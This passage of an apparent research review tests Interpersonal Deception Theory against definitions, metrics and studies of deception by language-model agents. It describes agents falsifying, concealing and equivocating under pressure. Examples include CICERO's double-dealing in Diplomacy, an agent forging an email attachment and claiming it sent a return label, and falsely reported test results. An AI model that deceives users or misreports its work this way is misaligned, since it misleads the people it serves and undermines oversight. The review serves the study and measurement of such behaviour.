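The definition excludes a submarine crew whose honest message about a minefield arrives garbled, because the crew did not intend the mistaken decision. It also excludes a tennis umpire who sincerely makes a wrong call. Ward and colleagues take their underlying definition from the philosopher Thomas Carson. They cite Sarkadi's model but not Buller and Burgoon, and their account differs from IDT's in two ways: the target must end up with a false belief, and the sender need only lack that belief, so someone who makes a claim without caring whether it is true can deceive.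 They accept that behaviour may not always reveal what an agent believes or intends.

### Definitions that set intent aside

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" in pursuit of some outcome other than saying what is true. They leave open whether AI systems literally have beliefs and goals. They focus instead on whether a system shows a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to mislead people and makes sense as a way of achieving something else, such as winning a game or pleasing a user.

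This definition covers cases that IDT would exclude. A language model may repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because its training rewarded imitating human text. The definition counts this as deception even if nothing in the model represents the claim as false. The strongest example cited for the definition, Meta's *Diplomacy* system CICERO, would also satisfy a stricter standard. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. The order of the messages rules out a simple change of plan.

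Park and colleagues suggest asking whether people would call the behaviour deceptive if a human did it. This test is sensible for judging risk, but it does not fully remove the problem of intent, because people usually judge whether someone was deceptive by asking what the speaker knew.

A survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), also called *AI Deception*, takes its definition from research on animal signals. At time t a sender emits a signal Y_t, and the receiver forms a belief X_t and takes an action A_t. The signal is deceptive if:

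- A_t brings the sender an actual or potential benefit;
- A_t is a rational response to X_t;
- X_t differs from what the sender believes, whether or not X_t is false.

The survey presents this as a definition by effects. The definition avoids attributing intention to the model, but its last condition still requires the sender to have a belief. The survey is also inconsistent about falsity, since elsewhere it makes deception depend on inducing false beliefs. Requiring a benefit excludes lies told purely for someone else's sake, which IDT covers.

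Chen and colleagues propose three observable signs to separate deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false or unsupported content by mistake. A deceptive signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar contexts, and it measurably affects what the receiver believes and does. These signs are more practical than the formal definition because researchers can test for them by changing the incentives.

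### Measuring what the listener believes

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure how far a conversation moves the listener from the truth. They represent the facts as a list f of ones and zeros, for true and false, and the listener's beliefs as a list b of probabilities. Over n messages from the speaker, belief misalignment is:

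R = (‖f − b_n‖₁ − ‖f − b_0‖₁) / n

The double bars denote the sum of the sizes of the errors on each fact, so R is the increase in total error per message. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a house is large, then raises it to 90% after the seller calls the house spacious. If the house is small, the error has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, so R is 0.4. A separate language model estimates the listener's beliefs from the dialogue.

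The researchers generated conversations in which one model tried to persuade another to view a house, eat healthily, give to charity or agree to a bargain. Twenty people then rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788. The next best measure, the size of the change in the listener's beliefs in either direction, reached 0.738, and a count of false statements reached 0.609. Belief misalignment did substantially better than counting false statements, but 60 dialogues are too few to conclude much from the gap between the top two measures.

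Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived in about 26% of turns without being told to. That figure matches the four-task average for a simpler measure, in which a language model judges whether each statement is deceptive, so it does not seem to come from the belief misalignment measure. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, were also old by late 2026.

Using the measure as a penalty in training reduced the misalignment score in the house-viewing task from 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained Llama model to 0.11, a drop of 77.6%. Average task reward also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40, although the results varied widely. The listener in these experiments had no instruction to be suspicious, so the results provide little evidence of how a speaker responds to doubt.

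### Information manipulation theory and DECOR

IDT's closest rival for classifying messages is McCornack's information manipulation theory, published in 1992. In this theory, deceivers secretly break conversational norms taken from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice held that people expect speakers to give enough information (quantity), tell the truth (quality), stay relevant (relation) and be clear (manner).

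Falsification roughly corresponds to breaking the expectation of quality, concealment to breaking quantity, and equivocation to breaking manner, or relation if the speaker changes the subject. Because one message can break several expectations, the rival scheme better handles answers that mix omission and vagueness. But it describes individual messages and explains much less about how the receiver's reaction shapes the next one.

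Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, turned the four dimensions into an auditing system for language models. It works entirely on text. One model splits the information available to the sender into single facts and gives each a weight w from 1 to 3 (decisive). Another model compares each fact with the response and scores its manipulation on each dimension as 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1. The system averages the four scores to get m for that fact, and combines the facts into an overall index:

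index = Σ(w × m) / Σw

Averaging makes the index lenient towards pure omission. A response that leaves out a decisive fact but breaks no other expectation gets at most 0.25 for that fact.

Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 responses by the model DeepSeek-R1, which two experts had labelled as deceptive or honest. They measured performance by the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so random guessing would score 0.5. DECOR reached 0.935, barely ahead of the best competing method at 0.931. Asking a model whether the response was deceptive gave 0.899. Across 15 models used as the auditor, DECOR's results ranged from 0.875 to 0.974.

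The theory may contribute less to performance than the division into facts. When the researchers kept the four dimensions but scored the information as a whole, performance dropped to 0.891, slightly below the score from simply asking. Of the four dimensions, removing quality lowered performance the most, even though the paper presents omission and distraction as the harder problem.

DECOR did much worse on conversations. On 47 dialogues of up to ten rounds, it scored 0.654 and the best competitor scored 0.597, each with an uncertainty of about 0.06. IDT might have something to add on conversations, but the paper cites Buller and Burgoon only as background.

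### One test report under seven definitions

Suppose the coding agent has read the log correctly. The developer does not know how many tests there are and will accept the code if they all seem to have passed. The agent could report "all tests pass" (falsification), "eight tests pass" (concealment) or "testing went largely as expected" (equivocation). Under IDT, all three are deceptive if the agent means to mislead.

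Under several other definitions, whether the last two count as deception depends on what the developer already knows. A developer who knows there are ten tests will infer from "eight tests pass" that two failed. That belief is true and the agent shares it, so the answer is not deceptive under the causal-game and signalling definitions. Sarkadi's Donald would foresee the inference and choose a different answer. DECOR might still record an omission, because it compares the report with the log and does not account for the developer's knowledge.

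The vague report may leave the developer with no definite belief. But if the developer accepts the code, and would have refused it had they known of the failures, then in Ward's sense they believe that the tests passed, even if they have doubts.

The table covers only the report "all tests pass". In the first two columns, the agent knows about the failures and wants the code accepted. In the third, it has misread the log and reports sincerely. In the last, all ten tests passed, but the agent has misread the log as showing two failures, so it believes its report is false.

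| Definition | Developer believes the report | Developer checks the log and is not fooled | Agent sincerely misreads the log | Intended lie turns out to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDT | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Donald and Ivan model | Deceptive | Deceptive, but fails | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Causal games | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
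| Systematic false beliefs | If part of a pattern | If part of a pattern | If part of a pattern | Not deceptive |
| Signalling | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Belief misalignment | Error rises | Error falls | Error rises | Error falls |
| DECOR | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | No manipulation |

The row for belief misalignment assumes that the researcher tracks one fact, whether every test passed. Tracking the ten tests separately can reverse the result. If the developer starts out thinking each test has a 50% chance of having passed, the total error is 5. If the developer then believes the claim "all tests pass", they are right about eight tests and wrong about two, so the error falls to 2. The lie has made the developer's beliefs more accurate overall while hiding the two facts that mattered. DECOR's weights are meant to address this problem, but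 belief misalignment as defined has no equivalent.

The definitions differ most clearly when the agent misreads the log. Belief misalignment and DECOR give a sincere mistake the same score as a lie, because neither takes into account how the agent interpreted the log. Park's definition excludes an isolated mistake, but could include an agent that was rewarded for good news in training and regularly misreads logs in its own favour. Under IDT, that agent would be unreliable but not deceptive.

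An experimenter can partly distinguish the cases with Ward's two counterfactual questions. The experimenter first tells the same agent plainly that two tests failed. If it now reports the failures, misreading is the more likely explanation for the original report; if it still writes "all tests pass", misreading cannot be the whole explanation. The experimenter then tells the agent that the developer will accept the code whatever the result. An agent that reports the failures only under this condition was probably hiding them to get the code accepted, but one that still writes "all tests pass" may simply have learned to end its reports that way.

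## What studies of AI agents found using the theory

Since October 2025, at least four studies have used the theory's three kinds of message to classify what language model agents write while they pursue a task. Only one of the four comes close to testing a claim about how sender and receiver influence each other.

### LH-Deception: a consultant and its supervisor

*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a consulting project for a start-up. One language model, the performer, works through 14 tasks, from market research to a launch plan, and each report builds on earlier ones. A second model, the supervisor, reads each attempt, updates a trust score between −1 and 1, and replies with feedback. The performer gets up to three attempts at each task. About half the tasks include an event that gives the performer a reason to be dishonest. In one, investors threaten to withdraw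 $500,000 unless they receive a validation report within two weeks.

After the project ends, a third model, the auditor, reads the whole history and decides whether and how the performer deceived the supervisor in each round. Its definitions of the three kinds of message closely follow the theory's, except that falsification also includes outside information that the performer attributes to the company's own files or fails to label as external.

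The auditor may record deception only if there is a plausible intent to mislead for advantage. Xu and colleagues explain that they treat any deviation related to an event as strategic falsification rather than hallucination, because the events reward deception. This weakens the safeguard, since they infer intent from motive alone. A model that habitually invents figures when it lacks data would also be recorded as deceptive.

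The researchers ran each of 11 models through the project 20 times. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest deception rate, at 21.4% of rounds, GPT-4o deceived in 63.7%, and DeepSeek V3-0324 had the highest rate, at 79.3%. Falsification was the main strategy. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

Three experts checked the auditor by labelling 155 rounds from ten runs. Their agreement with it was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.732 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But they judged only whether each round was deceptive, so the only check on the auditor's division of deception into three kinds was one expert's close reading of a single run.

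To study pressure, the researchers kept the events the same and changed only their intensity. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 20.7% at low pressure to 47.8% at critical pressure. GPT-4o's rose from 45.8% at low pressure to 64.7% at high pressure, then fell to 50.6% at critical pressure, where it tended to respond with statements about reliability. The uncertainty on GPT-4o's figures is between 7 and 15 percentage points, so both the rise and the fall are uncertain. Models that needed more attempts also deceived more (a correlation of 0.72), which suggests that some of the deception happened because the models couldn't do the work.

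Models that deceived more often earned less trust. Across the 11 models, the published averages for deception and trust have a correlation of about −0.80, although gpt-oss-120b deceived in 76.1% of rounds and still kept far more trust than GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues conclude that deception erodes trust, but they partly built this result into the simulation. They told the supervisor to consider falsification, concealment and equivocation when it scored trust, and gave it much the same rule about outside information as they gave the auditor. A human manager with an ordinary truth bias might trust a deceptive agent for much longer.

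The paper also describes "chains of deception", in which small lapses grow into fabrication unless the supervisor intervenes. In the main example, Qwen3-235B cites documents from earlier tasks without saying where they came from, and the supervisor praises the work. In the next task, the model attributes 33% of customer losses to one cause, but that figure does not appear in the file it cites. The chain has only two steps, and the researchers do not count the first as deception. The example also does not establish that correcting the first would have prevented the second.

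Another case suggests that it might not have. The supervisor told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the round whenever it cited an older file. Two rounds later, the model said it had "internalized the requirements" for tracing its sources, then cited an older file without identifying the round. This resembles the strategic response to suspicion in proposition 14, because the model presented itself as careful without becoming more careful. However, this is only one case, and it was chosen as an illustration.

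Xu and colleagues could have tested that proposition by comparing the performer's next message after a challenge with its next message after neutral feedback, since their supervisor raises concerns about honesty when its trust falls. Instead, they compared auditors. Across four models, the measured deception rate was an average of 7.1 percentage points higher when the auditor read the history rather than just the step after an event. This result supports examining whole conversations, but it doesn't show that the performer adapts to the supervisor.

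### AgentDecept: checking reports against actions

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use tools, unlike the performer in LH-Deception, which can only write. An auditor can therefore compare each report with a log of what the agent did. The agents work in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday services such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify. The researchers turned 257 tasks into 477 versions, each with one of six sources of pressure: an order from an authority, a threat to the agent's future use, a sponsor's preference, a corrupted tool or file, a user's mistaken premise or preference, or a limit on queries.

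In one task, a user asked the agent to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the attachment's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

Zhang and colleagues took the three categories from LH-Deception and attached a standard of evidence to each:

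- Falsification requires an explicit claim that the log contradicts.
- Concealment requires the agent to have left out a material fact it already knew, in a report that implied completeness or called for that fact.
- Equivocation requires evasive or minimising wording about a problem the agent had already observed.

An agent counts as knowing the result of an action only from the next turn, and a misleading statement does not count as deception if the agent later corrects it. These rules make concealment and equivocation much easier to verify than in LH-Deception. But falsification does not require proof that the agent knew its claim was false. The researchers tell the judge to exclude innocent errors, but an honest misreading of the log could still count as falsification, as it does under DECOR.

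Among nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived most often, in 24.8% of the tasks on which the judge reached a verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 15.0%, GPT-6 Astra in 1.7% and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. These rates are not comparable with LH-Deception's, which are shares of rounds rather than whole tasks.

Of the 414 classified cases in the combined results, 343 (83%) were falsification, 69 were concealment and two were equivocation. The coding rules contribute to this pattern because each misleading event gets one label, and falsification takes precedence. For example, an agent that claims to have imported all ten files when two failed has both stated a falsehood and hidden the failures, but the judge records only falsification. LH-Deception's rules would allow both labels.

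The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested. It votes three times on each task, and the system flags doubtful verdicts for human review, but a flag does not mean that anyone has reviewed the verdict. Every task has a version without pressure, which could show how much deception the pressure causes, but the main results give deception rates only for the pressured versions.

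To test the timing of pressure, Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived after receiving an authority's order at the start, and reran them with the order delayed. With a two-turn delay, the model deceived in 12 of 23 tasks. The researchers suggest that early orders may shape the agent's plan more. But the rate would probably have fallen on a rerun even without a delay, because they had chosen only tasks in which the model deceived the first time.

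They also trained detectors on the internal activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the agents' transcripts. The falsification detector ranked a deceptive transcript above an honest one 97.9% of the time, but it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts when false alarms were limited to 1% of neutral turns. Because the activations came from a model reading the transcripts, not from the agents that wrote them, they are not evidence that deceiving put the agents under any strain.

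AgentDecept uses only the theory's categories. The user assigns a task and receives a report but never questions the agent about it, so the user has no chance to express suspicion and the agent has no chance to respond to it.

### Two studies of *Among Us*

Interaction plays a larger part in the game *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks, and a few are impostors, who secretly kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the surviving players discuss who might be an impostor and vote on whom to eject.

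In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games, each with four to eight players, all controlled by Llama 3.2. They used Gemini to classify the statements made in meetings. Equivocation accounted for 91.2% of deceptive statements, falsification for 2.2% and concealment for 0.7%, and the remainder were missing or impossible to classify. None of the three kinds predicted who won.

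Equivocation rose with the number of ejections in a game (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to growing suspicion. But games with more ejections probably also contain more talk of every kind, because every ejection requires a meeting, and the researchers report that deceptive speech increased with communication in general. They also say that impostors shifted towards factual statements, such as denials and alibis, before an ejection, but in their data such statements made up a smaller share of impostors' speech before ejections (1.2%) than overall (1.7%).

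They came closest to testing an interactive claim when they asked whether one side's style of speech carried over to the other side in later rounds. They found no stable effect. This is only weak evidence against proposition 16, which says that the parties mostly reciprocate. About 98% of all statements were proposals or instructions, such as "Let's all check Electrical next", so there was little variation to reciprocate.

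Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, found almost the opposite pattern, with falsification making up 36.9% of deceptive acts and equivocation about 0.6%. They built a three-dimensional version of the game in Minecraft, in which agents receive images of their surroundings, walk around and attack each other. In their first experiment, GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B played 192 games, each with two impostors and six crewmates. Two of the researchers identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, 11 physical and 12 verbal, from 48 game logs, and a language model then labelled all the games.

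Ahn and colleagues suggest that impostors who can act physically, for example by pretending to do a task, have less need for vague speech. This can't explain much of the difference, because agents in the text-only games could also move, kill and pretend, although Milkowski and Weninger did not code those actions. When physical acts are excluded, falsification's share in the Minecraft games also rises, to 92% of verbal acts. Being able to act physically might reduce the total amount of verbal deception, but it does not explain why the remaining lies were so specific.

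Prompts are another possible cause. In half of the 192 games, the researchers told the impostor to act as "a skilled liar" and gave a vague alibi as an example of a bad one. But they later analysed 576 games in which the impostors received only the rules and their role. For the six models in those games, equivocation still made up between 0.3% and 1.0% of deceptive acts.

Differences in how the studies coded statements explain more. Ahn and colleagues class hedged speech as concealment, while Milkowski and Weninger class it as equivocation. Ahn's group also counts every counter-accusation as falsification, including some that one annotator had first labelled "vibe-based" or as suggesting several suspects at once. Those sound more like insinuation than definite false claims. The table shows the Minecraft results recalculated from the published counts.

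| Games and coding | Falsification | Concealment | Equivocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only games | 2.2% | 0.7% | 91.2% |
| Minecraft games, all deceptive acts | 36.9% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Minecraft games, verbal acts only | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Verbal acts, with hedging counted as equivocation | 92% | 1% | 8% |
| Verbal acts, with counter-accusations also counted as equivocation | 56% | 1% | 43% |

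The last row goes too far, since many counter-accusations were surely definite and false. Even so, it closes only about half of the gap.

How the text-only study classified statements probably explains some of the rest. A suggestion to check a room is neither true nor false, and Milkowski and Weninger list no category for honest speech. They also report deception types for crewmates, who have no killings to hide, so the equivocation label may have captured vagueness in general. They checked the classifier against human judgments on 50 statements and found 86% agreement, but if those statements were typical, labelling everything as equivocation would have done about as well.

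The models also differed. Llama 3.2 made hardly any factual claims in meetings, so it had few opportunities to make false ones, while Ahn's impostors regularly invented alibis and sightings. The results therefore probably differ because of both the models and the coding schemes. Applying both schemes to the same transcripts would separate the two effects. Until someone does that, neither study supports a general claim about which kind of deception AI agents use most.

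The studies agree more on whether talk wins games. In the Minecraft games, impostor victory had a correlation of 0.16 with falsification and 0.04 with equivocation, compared with 0.43 for killing after checking for witnesses, as expected given that impostors win by killing. Crewmates won 105 of the 192 games, but only seven of those by voting out the impostors, so meetings seldom decided the outcome.

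Ahn and colleagues do not test an interactive claim either. They describe one game in which the impostors held back from killing after a meeting and then defended themselves differently at the next one. This is suggestive but only an anecdote. They also mark the theory as not applicable to physical acts. That understates its scope, because an impostor pretending to work at a control panel is managing conduct and image, both of which the theory covers.

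### People as receivers

The theory describes truth bias and suspicion in people, so testing those claims requires human receivers. OpenDeception, by Yichen Wu and colleagues, simulates dialogues between AI agents to model deception and trust between people and AI. This lets researchers study scams and other harmful deception without exposing anyone to them. But a model playing a user may be more or less trusting than a real user, and only experiments with people can show which.

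In *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 220 users in Britain and the United States about misleading answers from ChatGPT, and interviewed 12 of them. The most common complaints were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated information (42%). "Banal deception", a term from the media scholar Simone Natale, covers outputs that mislead because of how people perceive the technology, without the machine intending to mislead, so they would not count as deception under IDT.

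After a misleading answer, 54% of respondents kept using ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Half held its designers responsible, 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users. Only 9% said they always checked its answers. These results fit the idea that people keep trusting after occasional deception, but the researchers recruited only people who remembered receiving deceptive responses. The survey therefore leaves out people who never noticed they were misled, the group in which truth bias would be strongest. It also relies on people's memories of their behaviour.

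In *RogueAI* (2026), people questioned two AI agents, knowing that the researchers had allowed exactly one of them to deceive. Players completed 415 games in Italian and identified the deceiver 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple rule based on signs such as brevity, hedging and unhelpfulness was right 75.6% of the time. Truth bias cannot explain the players' poor performance, because they had to accuse one of the two agents. They seem to have overlooked the cues. The agents' brevity and hedging look like leakage, but they could equally be a strategy of saying as little as possible.

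All the players in RogueAI had reason to be suspicious, so the results cannot show how suspicion affects players. In *Who are you?* (2026), by contrast, an AI imitates a particular person in a game, and the researchers do not tell participants that one of the players is an AI. They ask about suspicion afterwards, before revealing the deception, but do not vary it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory, and later corrected any false claims. This varied the AI's aim, not people's suspicion.

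Two experiments on warnings come closer. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people chat with an AI for three turns, and then only one of two groups receives disclosures about its manipulative tactics. *AI Watchdog* (2026) uses scripted manipulative messages and displays alerts in only some conditions. Both sets of warnings should make people more suspicious, although manipulation need not involve deception. But the researchers measure the warnings' effects on people: their beliefs and opinions of the assistant in the first experiment, and their recognition of manipulation and their compliance in the second. Because the manipulative messages in *AI Watchdog* are scripted, the AI could not change them in response to a wary user.

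No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied a person's suspicion while an AI deceived them and then measured how the AI's messages changed. No study from those years appears to use the theory to examine people lying to conversational agents, either. Propositions 12 to 14, on how receivers reveal suspicion and how senders notice and respond to it, therefore remain untested with current AI systems, whether the AI or the person is the deceiver.
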